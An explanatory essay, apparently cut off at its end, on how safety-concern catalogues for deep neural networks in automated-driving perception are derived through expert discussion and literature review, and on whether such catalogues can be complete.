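# Catalogues of machine-learning safety concerns: how they are derived and whether they can be complete

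## What is a safety concern, and what does a catalogue of them promise?

Automated vehicles observe the road through cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Engineers widely use deep neural networks (DNNs) to turn the sensor data into a description of the scene, including its pedestrians, lanes and traffic signs. A DNN is a layered model whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. DNNs can fail in ways their developers did not foresee, even when no part of the vehicle is broken. Safety engineers have therefore published lists of the underlying reasons why a network might fail dangerously. They call each reason a safety concern, and a list meant for reuse across projects is a catalogue.

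Engineers at the German automotive supplier Bosch wrote one of the founding lists. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) names nine concerns. Some of the same engineers later revised the list into fourteen, which *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) presents as comprehensive. Whether such lists can be complete matters because engineers base arguments about vehicle safety on them.

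### How a detector learns

To train a network to find stop signs in camera images, developers record many images, and people draw a box around each sign and label it. The network learns from these examples rather than from a description of a stop sign. Training on labelled examples is called supervised learning.

In the statistical terms that Willers and colleagues use, X is the input (an image) and Y is the answer (the objects in it and where they are). The developers want a network that estimates p(Y = y | X = x), the probability of each possible answer given the image. They collect a dataset of N images x₁ … x_N with labels y₁ … y_N, and they adjust the network's parameters θ, the numerical weights inside its layers, to make the following quantity small:

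L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The loss is a sum over the recorded images. An image adds about 0.1 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives that label a probability of only 0.01. Stochastic gradient descent changes the parameters in many small steps that tend to lower the loss. The resulting network does well on the recorded images, and the developers expect the regularities in the pixels that lowered the loss to hold on the road too.

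This procedure does not specify what the network must output for an image outside the dataset. The loss is at best a partial specification. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, ignores which mistakes are dangerous, although, as Abrecht and colleagues point out, mistaking a person for road surface is worse than mistaking a bus for a truck. Two networks with the same loss can have quite different weaknesses. Inspecting the trained parameters does not help much, because people mostly cannot tell from them which features of an image led to an output.

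The missing specification is also the reason for using a network. Nobody can describe pedestrians precisely enough for a hand-written rule to recognise every one, but a network can recognise them without such a description.

Engineers cannot test every input, because even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with about 24,000 digits. They narrow the problem by stating an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which they design the driving system, such as road types, weather and time of day. An automated vehicle developed for highways does not have to cope with mountain roads. But an ODD is written in words like "rain" and "urban", which describe a scene far more coarsely than pixels do. Willers and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to this gap. People analyse a hard scene by its lighting, its objects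 and their behaviour, while a network's errors depend on pixel values, so it may fail for reasons a person would not think of.

### From concern to hazard

ISO 26262, the older standard for road-vehicle electronics, covers faults, meaning hardware that breaks or software that deviates from its specification. A car that drives past a stop sign because its detector has never encountered that design of sign has no fault in this sense. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such hazards. Its subject, which engineers shorten to SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise without a fault.

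The standard's cause-and-effect model starts with a functional insufficiency in a component, which ISO (2022) divides into gaps in the specification and limits of technical performance. A triggering condition, meaning a specific circumstance in the driving scenario, activates the insufficiency. The component then produces a wrong output or none, called an output insufficiency, which may contribute to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. Abrecht and colleagues add the safety concern at the start of this chain, as the source of the functional insufficiency. They illustrate the chain with two stop signs. One has a design absent from the training data, and the other stands in a scene with an adversarial patch, a pattern made to mislead the network.

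| Link in the chain | Unfamiliar stop sign | Stop sign with a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern | The training data held no similar signs | Brittleness: changes that leave the meaning of a scene intact can change the output |
| Functional insufficiency | The network does not generalise to this design | The network misses signs when certain patterns are present |
| Triggering condition | Such a sign stands on the route | The patch is in the scene |
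| Output insufficiency | No stop sign detected | No stop sign detected |
| Hazardous behaviour | The vehicle does not stop | The vehicle does not stop |

The last two rows are the same for both signs, which is the main reason for listing concerns and not just wrong outputs. An engineer cannot work out what to repair from "missed stop sign" alone. For the unfamiliar sign, a monitor that flags unseen data during operation may help. For the patch, Abrecht and colleagues suggest adversarial training (training on deliberately misleading inputs) or fusion with other sensors.

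Each link can also fail to lead to the next. If the network mistakes the unfamiliar sign for another sign that requires a stop, the vehicle stops and no hazard follows. A concern makes a wrong output more likely, but not certain for any particular image. A triggering condition can also be a combination of factors rather than a single exotic object. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an error model for AI-based driving, treats the triggering condition for a missed object as the object itself together with whatever else kept the detector from finding it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.

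ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and another standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks on vehicle vulnerabilities. The patched sign therefore fits awkwardly within ISO 21448. The brittleness behind it still falls within the subject, because lighting, weather and sensor noise can also trigger that brittleness without an attacker.

For Willers and colleagues, a safety concern is either a direct root of a functional insufficiency or a black-box characteristic that makes safety hard to assess. The 2024 definition mentions only sources of insufficiency, yet the 2024 list includes entries such as the incomprehensibility of networks and performance metrics that ignore safety. These entries mostly hide weaknesses and do not obviously create them. The actual lists better fit the broader wording, under which a safety concern is any underlying issue that can make a neural network fail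 in a way that harms safety or can keep engineers from noticing that it will.

Other groups classify the problems differently. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) sorts the "DNN insufficiencies" of highly automated driving (HAD) into five categories. One is lack of plausibility, as when a network predicts a pedestrian of physically impossible size. Abrecht and colleagues object that such categories name properties the network lacks, whereas a safety concern names the source of the lack. Two lists about the same network can therefore both be reasonable and share almost no entries, so a claim that a list is complete has to specify what kind of thing it lists.

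### What engineers do with a catalogue

A catalogue lists safety concerns separately from their mitigations. The concerns follow from the application and the network's task, so a list for driving perception can serve many projects. Mitigations depend on the specific system and usually have to be changed for another one.

A catalogue also divides work between teams. Abrecht and colleagues sort their concerns by source (the open world, the data, the network itself, and analysis and evaluation), partly so that each team can take responsibility for the relevant ones. For example, data engineers can handle poor labels, but a metric that counts a pedestrian 500 metres away the same as one directly in front of the car needs someone who knows the driving function.

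The most demanding use of a catalogue is in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) show how a catalogue entry becomes evidence, using the example of a driverless regional train. A network in the train marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. One concern is inaccurate data labels. If one annotator marks only the metal rails and another marks the whole track structure, the network learns from contradictory examples.

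The engineers break this concern down into three goals: controlling the labelling process, measuring how much label errors affect performance, and detecting bad labels automatically. They give each goal requirements that are either met or not. To measure the effect of label errors, they train the same network once on accurate labels and once on deliberately degraded ones, test both on accurately labelled images, and require the difference in performance to stay below a threshold ε fixed beforehand. They repeat this process for every concern that applies to the system and record the concerns, life-cycle stages, requirements and measures in one table, which shows any concern that has no measure against it.

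That only works for concerns in the table. If nobody has listed poor labels, there is no goal or requirement for them, and no empty cell for anyone to notice.

Willers and colleagues write that releasing a driving system requires a comprehensive argument that all concerns related to its safety are "identified, understood and mitigated". Engineers can use tests and documents to show that every listed concern is under control, but release requires showing this for every concern that matters for the system. The first establishes the second only if the list includes every concern that matters, and evidence about the listed concerns cannot show that it does. Better label checks, for example, do not make it likelier that the list covers everything else. The safety argument therefore depends on the list being complete. Schnitzer and colleagues accept this dependence when they call a comprehensive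 list the foundation of their method. They also advise adding new concerns as these come to light, which is sensible but concedes that the list may have gaps on the day of release.

One can object that this makes the list too important. Some evidence does not depend on it. If a car misses a stop sign on a randomly routed test drive, testers can see the failure whether or not anyone had listed its cause, and Willers and colleagues hold that testers can find unknown problems only by this kind of chance. A mitigation can also help against more than one concern. Sensor fusion helps against both misleading patches and detections that flicker from frame to frame, so it may well help against a concern that nobody has named.

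The objection is right as far as it goes. A missing entry does not have to mean an open hazard. But the same engineers regard covering the whole problem space by driving as practically infeasible, and for that reason combine field testing with measures aimed at known concerns. A good part of the argument still runs through the list. (Containment would not be enough on its own either, since Willers and colleagues leave open when a concern counts as sufficiently mitigated.)

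The same way of thinking now appears in standards. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes properties of AI systems from which a manufacturer can build a safety claim, and includes clauses on a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause and assurance arguments. ISO moved ISO 21448 to the stage "to be revised" in October 2025, and ISO/PAS 8800 to the same stage in February 2026.

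### Three senses of "complete"

Completeness of kinds means that every type of concern that matters has an entry. Suppose a catalogue covers unrepresentative data, brittleness and unreliable confidence values, but has no entry for labelling errors. If the annotators of a pedestrian dataset routinely skipped people half hidden behind parked cars, the network learns to skip them too, and its omissions count as correct in testing because the same people labelled the test set. Nothing in the catalogue prompts engineers to look for this cause. A single failure that fits no entry refutes a claim to completeness of kinds, while many failures that do fit only make the claim more plausible.

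The claim of completeness is also easy to satisfy with vague entries. A list containing only "the network may be wrong" would be complete but useless. The claim is therefore useful only at a given granularity, meaning how finely the list divides its subject. Abrecht and colleagues give a workable test for where to divide, which is whether the difference affects what engineers can do. For example, they separate shifts caused by a changing world from shifts caused by a different camera, because engineers cannot control the former.

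Completeness of instances means that engineers have found every concrete case under each type. Electric scooters show how this differs from completeness of kinds. Many detection datasets contain no scooter riders, and a detector trained on them would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. A catalogue with an entry for changes in the world over time covers scooters as a kind, but engineers could not learn from that entry that scooters were coming, or that their riders would get the wrong label and perhaps the wrong predicted speed. Completeness of instances is out of reach for an open road. Abrecht and colleagues say that nobody can anticipate all rare cases, especially at the pixel level, and a case that looks ordinary to a person may be a rare one for the network.

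A claim of completeness relative to a stated scope covers everything inside a boundary that the engineers have drawn, and it can be exact. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating how a perception component performs in different situations, describes the ODD by a few context dimensions with finitely many values and takes all combinations: S = C₁ × C₂ × … × C_k. With rain (yes or no), wind (low or high) and time (day or night), there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations, and a team that has tested its detector in all eight can claim complete coverage. This example has no dimension for low sun on a wet road. If glare blinds the camera, the failure falls within one of the eight tested situations, among many harmless images, and the team's claim is still true.

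The train case shows the same thing with more realistic conditions. For the robustness of the track detector, Schnitzer and colleagues derive from the ODD six conditions that can degrade it: sensor noise, bad lighting, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partial occlusion and geometrical transformations. They leave out adversarial attacks because the train's risk analysis rated their likelihood as negligible. Shortening a list this way is legitimate if the reason is written down where an assessor can dispute it. Schnitzer and colleagues still find it difficult to claim that the list is complete, and they require a further search for unknown conditions that degrade the detector.

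The fourteen concerns apply to perception networks trained with supervision, in vehicles whose sensors and intended use stay fixed, so "comprehensive" can only mean comprehensive within that scope. The scope also has to match what the vehicle actually meets, and a vehicle sometimes leaves its operational design domain (ODD). *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that safety should include an acceptable response when an unforeseen event forces the vehicle out of its ODD at short notice. A list confined to the ODD could be complete within its scope and still have no entry for such an exit.

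## How do groups of experts draw up a list?

The quickest way to get a list of safety concerns is for people who build and assess machine-learning systems to write down what worries them. Abrecht and colleagues describe the revised Bosch list as the result of discussions among safety experts. They also mapped the old list to the new one, so readers can check entry by entry what the experts added in four years of discussion.

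### From nine entries to fourteen

Four engineers in Bosch's automated-driving unit wrote the 2020 paper. Two of them, Stephanie Abrecht and Shervin Raafatnia, wrote the revision with Alexander Hirsch and Matthias Woehrle, who also work at Bosch. The table follows the revision's mapping and takes the labels in the third column from it.

| 2020 concern | 2024 concern | Label | 2024 category |
|---|---|---|---|
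| Data distribution is not a good approximation of the real world | Highly limited specifiability of the ODD | Extended | Open world |
| (same 2020 concern) | Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | Extended | Open world |
| (same 2020 concern) | Susceptibility to data biases | Extended | Data |
| (same 2020 concern) | Domain mismatch | Extended | Data |
| Distributional shift over time | Distributional shift over time | Same | Open world |
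| Incomprehensible behaviour | Incomprehensibility | Same | Network |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Same | Analysis and evaluation |
| Unreliable confidence information | Uncertainty quantification challenges | Extended | Network |
| Brittleness | Brittleness | Same | Network |
| Inadequate separation of test and training data | Leakage in the development cycle | Same | Data |
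| Dependence on labelling quality | Insufficient labelling quality | Same | Data |
| Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Extended | Analysis and evaluation |
| None | Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | New | Network |
| None | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | New | Analysis and evaluation |

Specifiability is how precisely engineers can describe the ODD. Domain mismatch means that the development data come from a different source than the data on the road, such as another camera or a simulator. Leakage means that information about the test data influences development, for example when neighbouring frames of one video appear in both the training set and the test set. The long tail is the enormous number of situations that each occur very rarely.

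Abrecht and colleagues dropped none of the nine old concerns and merged none, so each has at least one successor. The list grew by five entries, three of which come from dividing a single paragraph of the 2020 paper into four concerns. In that paragraph, Willers and colleagues had already warned that describing data by daylight, weather and the look of objects may leave out things that matter at the level of pixels (now limited specifiability), that a dataset can over-represent some factors and under-represent others (bias), and that engineers may disregard small differences in sensor position and angle between vehicle variants (domain mismatch). Their general worry that the data resemble the road too little became insufficient coverage.

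This split is useful because a team fixes a shortage of wheelchair users in its images differently from a camera that sits ten centimetres too high. Under bias, Abrecht and colleagues now also discuss fairness, which requires that a detector not do systematically worse for some groups of people. They add that correcting a bias can have side effects, because extra data for a rare case may change how the network handles other cases.

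The revision broadened the concern about metrics as well as renaming it. The 2020 complaint was that ordinary metrics count a distant pedestrian like a near one, which makes a network look less safe than it is. Abrecht and colleagues add the opposite and more dangerous error, in which an average over many large, unobstructed objects can hide failures on the difficult ones. They also include slow detection under this concern, since a car at 100 km/h travels about 14 metres during a half-second delay. The 2020 list did not include slow networks. An earlier list by another group makes efficiency a separate category, which Abrecht and colleagues chose not to do. Slowness is probably the closest the revision comes to a discovery, but it is not counted separately among the fourteen concerns.

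The later version mostly adds depth to the concern about confidence. Willers and colleagues had observed that networks tend to be overconfident, especially on inputs far from their training data. The later version distinguishes uncertainty in the data (a blurred image) from uncertainty in the model (too few similar images in training). It adds that a network's uncertainty estimate can itself be wrong, and that some uncertainties may not be quantifiable by the model or even by the whole system.

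Some entries marked "same" changed too. The 2020 entry on labels was mainly about people drawing boxes by hand, while the new one includes labels from sensors and algorithms. This fits the revised list's wider scope, which also covers training methods in which a network learns partly from unlabelled data. The entry on brittleness now includes detections that flicker between video frames, a problem that Willers and colleagues had discussed only as something for better metrics to catch.

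### Why the two new entries appeared

Abrecht and colleagues include the entry on model building because the earlier paper had treated the training process as a black box. A training choice made for one purpose can have harmful side effects. Adversarial training, for instance, can lower performance on ordinary images or make a network less robust to other kinds of corruption. Engineers who know about such effects may need extra checks, for example of the assumptions behind data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the recorded images to the training set. Mirroring an image of a pedestrian still produces a valid example, but mirroring a turn-left sign changes its meaning to "turn right".

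This looks like a change of scope. The 2020 paper had already traced one insufficiency, overconfidence, to the standard training loss, but it had no entry for training choices in general.

The entry on misalignment uses a model with three circles, which represent what the engineers intend, what they specify and what the finished system does. Suppose a team wants its car to notice anyone who might enter the road. It tells its annotators to label "pedestrians", and they mark people who stand or walk. The trained network may then respond mostly to upright shapes and miss a child crouching to tie a shoe. Each step lost part of what the team intended, although nobody made an obvious mistake.

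Abrecht and colleagues concede that intentions and requirements normally belong to systems and safety engineering, and so could be left out of a list about networks. They include them because training creates a network's specification implicitly, and because they want systems, safety and machine-learning engineers to talk to each other about it. This entry, too, deliberately widens the list's scope, but it was also partly influenced by recent work they cite on the importance of aligning high-level intentions with the properties that emerge in trained models.

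Three of the five additional entries therefore come from a split and two from a wider scope. Neither of the two new entries comes with an example of a failure that did not fit any of the original nine. This could be mild support for the 2020 list, since several years of feedback apparently forced no correction, or it could be because the people who gave the feedback had worked on similar systems and read the same papers as the authors. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing who gave the feedback.

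### Who took part, and when did they stop?

Neither Bosch paper explains how its experts drew up the list. Willers and colleagues do not say how they arrived at nine concerns, though they thank two named reviewers and the consortium of Safe AI, a publicly funded German research project. Abrecht and colleagues mention discussions among experts in automated driving and safe AI, and feedback from the engineers involved, but not how many people took part, who employed them or what their disciplines were. They also do not say how the group proposed entries or whether it rejected any. Neither paper gives a rule for when to stop looking for more concerns.

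A group might stop because its last three meetings produced no new entry, which is weak evidence that it has used up what its members know. Another might stop because its paper is due. If both published the same fourteen concerns, a reader could not tell which group had searched harder. Willers and colleagues remarked that the validity of a list other researchers had drawn from the literature remained to be shown, and the same is true of their own list.

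These are engineering papers and do not claim to study expert opinion. A concern can be real even if nobody recorded how it was chosen, and readers can check most entries against the cited experiments. But without a record of the discussion, it is harder to judge whether a list is "comprehensive", because that depends on whether any concerns were left out.

Two other groups left better records. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) reports on SMILE, a Swedish project on verifying and validating machine learning in vehicles. Its partners were the research institute RISE, the truck maker Volvo AB, the car maker Volvo Cars and the engineering firms QRTech and Semcon. The project held six monthly workshops with automotive practitioners. At the same time, researchers reviewed the academic literature, starting from 14 papers and following citations to earlier and later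 work until they had 64.

The researchers first tried to sort the challenges in these papers under five AI safety problems that Google Brain researchers had published in 2016, but too many did not fit. They therefore built seven categories from the papers themselves: state-space explosion (the input space is too large to test), robustness, systems engineering, transparency, requirements specification, test specification and adversarial attacks. In the summer of 2017, they used a questionnaire to ask practitioners to rate the importance of each category. Of the 49 people who answered, 20 were from the automotive industry and 14 from aerospace.

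The workshops produced three themes of their own: how robust networks are, how engineers can verify and validate them, and how they work with conventional components. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the work has "limited traceability and replicability". They do not say how many people attended, and they announce a discussion of threats to validity but do not include it. They do report which companies took part, how often the participants met, and at which meetings the researchers presented results from the literature.

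A French working group published the fullest record of its members. Its white paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), examines the obstacles to certifying systems that contain machine learning. The group belonged to DEEL, a French-Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning. The paper names 28 contributors from 11 organisations, including Airbus, Thales, Renault, the automotive supplier Continental and the railway operator SNCF. Sixteen more people reviewed the second version, including one from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft.

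The group first asked what properties a system based on machine learning should have to be certified. It listed eight: auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability. The members regarded these as necessary but not sufficient. They then looked for obstacles to each property in three ways. They went through a typical development process to find where a designer could introduce a fault, compared machine learning with difficult technologies that regulators already certify, and worked backwards from learning methods with convenient properties, such as decision trees, to the problems these methods could solve.

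This produced seven main challenges. Six are properties from the first list, and the seventh, probabilistic assessment, is new. Auditability and maintainability are no longer listed separately, because the group held that properties outside the seven can often be linked to one of them. The three analyses explain in detail why each property is hard to achieve, but they did little to change the kinds of problem listed. The group had largely settled those at the start, and the white paper reports only that members discussed the definitions in light of the literature and existing standards.

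The members also present their paper as a snapshot of unfinished work. The paper covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, and it leaves out cybersecurity. The members mention that one difficulty of certifying a system by its properties is proving that the chosen properties cover every certification objective.

### What a mixed group can see

A group has an advantage over a reading list when its members know things that nobody has written down, or when one of them has solved a problem that another thinks is new. The record of the SMILE workshops has a good example of such unwritten knowledge, from a discussion between truck makers and car makers about camera height. A truck carries its camera much higher than a car does, so they asked how far a truck maker could reuse images recorded from a car, and whether it should instead collect its own and benefit from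 the better view. They were discussing domain mismatch years before that name entered the Bosch list. A group from a car maker alone would have had less reason to think of it.

The same workshops raised a concern about training data, which none of the seven categories from the literature covers. The participants agreed that a network can never become robust unless its training data is carefully selected, including where the cameras were, how they pointed and in which country they recorded. The Bosch list has a data category with four entries. But the questionnaire asked practitioners to rate the seven categories from the literature, so they didn't rate training data, although the workshops had treated it as essential. A survey of this kind can show that experts find the listed items important, but it can't show whether any are missing unless respondents can also write in their own.

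Sixteen of the 49 respondents commented on a finding from the literature review, and a few used the comment to name challenges outside the seven categories. One automotive respondent raised the uncertainty of sensor data, and someone from the process industry named the gap in knowledge between companies and regulators. These additions were few, but they came from people who answered individually, some of them from outside the automotive industry.

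The DEEL group combined specialists in certification with specialists in machine learning. Its aviation members knew that regulators had approved opaque components before, because aircraft contain commercial processors so complex that engineers treat them partly as black boxes. Delseny and colleagues therefore asked how regulators accept those processors, and whether the same reasoning could work for a neural network.

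Much of the confidence in a processor comes from experience. Many other devices use the same chip, it has been in service for years, and people find new errors in it less and less often. It also has a narrow, strictly defined interface, the instruction set, which every program uses in the same way. A network for one specific task has neither the large number of users nor such an interface, so the group concluded that the solution hardly carries over. The group reached a similar conclusion about Kalman filters, which estimate the position of an aircraft from noisy measurements. These filters also depend on empirical data, but a dedicated standard prescribes their tests, and engineers have a precise statistical model of the environment the filters work in, which nobody has for a street.

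These comparisons added no entries to the list, though they clarified what the existing ones mean. Opacity alone does not prevent certification, but it is a harder problem in a component that has little service history and an input nobody can describe.

The same group also reported a failed attempt. Such reports are rare, and this one is useful because it shows where the analysis stops. The group had planned to trace each possible mistake in development to its effect on the safety of the system. One such mistake is to set all of a network's weights to zero before training, which usually keeps the units in a layer from learning different things. Training proved too opaque and complex to trace such a mistake all the way to a hazard, so the group settled for tracing it to an intermediate property such as robustness. The Bosch papers do not mention any similar failed attempts, though there may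 have been some.

### How a group goes wrong

The SMILE record also shows some weaknesses of group work. Borg and colleagues report that robustness dominated many of the discussions, but participants found it hard to define and usually translated it as "something you can trust". The researchers helped them reach a shared understanding with the simple example of a camera that detects animals, where the detector can be right or wrong in only four ways. They still called for a separate study of what the industry means by robustness. Members of a group can agree that a concern is important while having different failures in mind, so the resulting list entry may cover several concerns or none in particular.

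In the questionnaire, 29 of the 49 respondents rated robustness as extremely important, more than for any other challenge. This seemed to confirm the workshops' findings, but the researchers recruited respondents mainly through the project's extended network and professional groups on LinkedIn. Some respondents may well have heard the workshop discussions or talked with people who had, in which case the result would be more a repetition of the workshops' opinions than independent support for them.

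People's ratings also depended on what they knew. Respondents with more skill in machine learning gave higher ratings to transparency (a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly) and to state-space explosion (0.54). Borg and colleagues suggest that non-experts find these two problems hard to grasp. The preprint of the article, *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), reports that 12 of the 49 people gave no rating for state-space explosion, compared with 7 for robustness. No respondent claimed to be an expert in machine learning. A panel with a different mix of skills could have ranked the seven items differently, and would presumably have proposed different ones.

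The people who run a workshop also influence its results. The SMILE researchers repeatedly reminded participants to think about the whole system and not just the network. The workshops then gave particular attention to the safety cage, a supervisor around the network that hands control to conventional software when an input looks unfamiliar. When the project later chose safety cages as its next topic, the researchers cited the participants' strong encouragement as their main reason. The choice may be sound, and survey respondents supported related ideas, but it is impossible to tell from the record how far the organisers had steered the practitioners towards safety cages.

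Working for a single employer also narrows the range of experience. Engineers at one supplier work with similar sensors, customers and release procedures, and they may take for granted what an outsider would question. The Bosch group had outside contact through the Safe AI project, which used the nine concerns to structure its safety argument, according to Abrecht and colleagues. This helped to test whether the concerns were usable. But if the feedback for the revision came from the same project, the people who gave it had been sorting their problems under the nine headings for some time. They would more easily think of a better way to divide those headings than of a concern outside them. The mapping, with its one big split, is consistent with this.

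Some of the same people also work on more than one list. Raafatnia, who wrote both Bosch papers, co-wrote another group's list of network insufficiencies, and one of the two reviewers thanked in 2020 appears to have co-written a third list. When such lists resemble each other, it may be partly because the same people worked on them.

Some remedies take little effort. Members can write down their own concerns before anyone speaks, so that the first confident speaker does not set the agenda. In the Delphi method, experts answer questionnaires separately over several rounds and see the group's anonymous answers between rounds, so a junior engineer can disagree with a senior one without confronting him in person. Experts also answered the SMILE questionnaire separately, but it had only one round and its items were fixed beforehand. A group can also keep a record of every proposed entry, with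 the reason for accepting or rejecting it. Such a record would take a page or two and would have answered most of the questions that the Bosch papers leave open.

None of this corrects for experts having read the same work. Borg and colleagues describe their workshops and literature review as independent tracks, but discussions at the start of the project supplied search terms for the review, and the researchers presented its findings at the fourth and sixth workshops. The two tracks therefore agreed partly because each had informed the other.

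The same thing happens on a larger scale as lists circulate. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) still cites the nine Bosch concerns. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), on practitioners' insights into leakage, cites the SMILE article. Work like the second paper can tell engineers a great deal about a concern already on their list, but it is unlikely to turn up a missing one. An engineer who names brittleness in a workshop today may be thinking of a failure she has seen or a paper she has read, and nobody can tell which from the finished list.

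## What does a literature review find, and what does it inherit?

A literature review collects safety concerns from published documents rather than from what a group of people can recall. Its main advantage is that outsiders can check it. Each entry in the list should be traceable to a paper, and anyone who repeats the search should find roughly the same papers.

Reviewers search a database of publications for chosen terms. They apply written rules about which results to keep, read the remaining papers and mark every passage that names a problem. Papers often use different names for the same problem, so the reviewers group the matching passages, and each group becomes an entry in the list. Some reviewers stop when they have read everything the search returned. Others stop at saturation, the point at which further papers yield no new entries. Reviewers can lose a concern at any of these steps,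 and the later steps usually can't recover it.

### From 885 papers to ten challenges

In *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*, Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019) searched the literature for the challenges of using neural networks where errors can do harm, and for methods to address each challenge. Most of them worked at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering. Willers and colleagues thought the validity of this review was still unproven.

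Seven people, three of them senior experts, built a search string from keywords in papers that senior experts had picked. They revised it over 13 rounds, checking random samples of the results each time. The final string required a paper's title, abstract or keywords to include a term for neural networks or machine learning, a safety term such as "safety" or "mission critical", and a word such as "challenge", "problem" or "risk". In September 2018 they ran it in a single database, Scopus, and kept only computer-science articles and conference papers in English. The search returned 885 documents.

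Five researchers judged the first 50 documents together to make sure they understood the rules the same way. They then screened all 885 in changing pairs, mostly by title. They kept papers on networks whose errors could lead to harm, and on methods or challenges for such networks. They excluded systems in which a human operator makes the final decision. This left 185 documents, which three people checked again in full text. They also removed applications in which a separate safety channel could catch the network's errors, and applications whose authors reported no problem with the network. After this check, 43 documents remained.

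Four researchers divided the 43 papers among themselves and attached a short label to each passage that named a challenge or a method. They compared labels in weekly meetings and later sorted them into clusters. Labels that fitted nowhere went onto a separate list until someone found a suitable cluster. Senior experts then checked whether the clusters were plausible. The result was 54 methods and ten challenges:

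- interpretability
- the development process for networks
- training data with an appropriate distribution
- noisy real-world data
- generalisation
- convergence (whether training settles on a good solution)
- assurance of safety-related properties
- safety at run time
- verification and validation
- robustness against adversarial attacks

Several of these are not causes of failure. Verification, for instance, is a task that engineers find difficult. The researchers had tried to identify causes by using a separate label for the characteristics of networks that create the challenges, such as training runs that end in different results. But the papers rarely mentioned such characteristics and rarely linked them to particular challenges, so the researchers dropped the label from the analysis. This suggests that the papers they had selected contained few root causes, so even a careful reading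 could not have found many.

Only a few months after this review, Willers and colleagues, four engineers at the supplier Bosch, published the company's first list, which has nine concerns. Two of the nine, changes in the world over time and metrics that ignore safety, are missing from the ten challenges that the review drew from a search through 885 documents. A third, inadequate separation of test and training data, appears only indirectly, because one of the review's 54 methods is to keep the datasets separate. The review also lists convergence, which the Bosch engineers left out.

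### What the filters removed

Adler and colleagues express confidence that their list is complete, but only as a list of the challenges "currently within the scope of researchers" who develop networks for safety-critical use. This limited claim is sensible, but its strength depends on how well the 43 papers they reviewed represent what those researchers were thinking about.

The search string limited which papers the review could find. A paper showing how tiny changes to an image mislead a classifier would not have turned up unless it also used one of the safety terms in its title, abstract or keywords. On the basis of the literature, the review links only one method to adversarial attacks, compared with 19 for verification and validation. Adler and colleagues conclude that safety researchers had not studied these attacks much. This may well be true, but machine-learning researchers had been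 studying them intensively for years, mostly without using the safety terms the search required.

The exclusion rules had a similar effect. The reviewers understandably left out systems in which a person makes the final decision, because a network's error does not directly cause harm in them. But papers about such systems are the most likely to report that people trust a machine's advice too readily, and none of the ten challenges concerns the people who work with the network.

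The reviewers left out 28 of the 185 documents because they could not get the full text. Of the 157 they could read, they kept 43, or 27 per cent. If the missing documents were similar, about eight of them would have belonged in the review, but nobody can say whether those eight would have added a new challenge.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they used one database where the usual guidance recommends several, and that only one person extracted the labels from each paper, so important passages may have been missed. This openness is the method's main advantage over an unrecorded discussion, because a critic can change a particular rule and run the search again. But Adler and colleagues do not report which paper each of the ten challenges first appeared in. The list would deserve more confidence if the last new challenge had come from the twelfth paper than if it had come from the forty-second.

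The review accepted only peer-reviewed publications, so no change to the search string could have found what companies had learned and kept to themselves, such as the truck makers' worry about camera height. A concern also takes time to get from a test track into a journal, and the literature review adds a further delay, in this case a year between search and publication.

### Lists made from earlier lists

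Many lists draw more on other lists than on a database search. In *A Practical Overview of Safety Concerns and Mitigation Methods*, Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu (2022) discussed the Bosch list, among others, and objected that earlier lists were vague, impractical or incomplete. They set out to give a "practical and complete" list for networks that process images. Its nine entries are incomplete datasets, inadequate datasets, insufficient or noisy datasets, ill-matched architecture, unfitting metrics, incompatible benchmarks, black-box behaviour, defective hardware and a hostile environment.

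Two years later, the same list had eight entries. In his doctoral thesis, *Deep Neural Classifiers in Safety-Critical Applications*, Bakhshi Germi (2024) combined metrics and benchmarks into one concern and again called the list complete. The list became shorter without losing any content, which is a good reason not to infer much from a list's length.

The thesis also shows where the entries about data come from. Citing a single earlier work, Bakhshi Germi describes an ideal training dataset as complete (it covers the defined inputs and outputs), adequate (it has the same distribution as the data in use), ample (it has enough examples) and clean (its labels are correct and it is free of noise). He treats the lack of each property as a fault and combines the last two faults into one entry. This is an elegant way to derive a list, because if the four properties cover everything a dataset needs,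 their opposites cover everything that can be wrong with it.

That condition is the weak point, because a training dataset can have all four properties and still overlap with the test data. The Bosch engineers list this as leakage, while the thesis has no separate entry for it. The thesis does include defective hardware, which neither Bosch list contains and which ISO 26262 already covers as a fault. Some of the difference between the lists therefore comes only from different decisions about scope.

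*AI Hazard Management* (2023), by Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, makes it much easier to see what came from which source. It lists 24 "AI hazards", meaning underlying causes that keep an AI system from doing what it should. The safety argument for the driverless train builds on this work.

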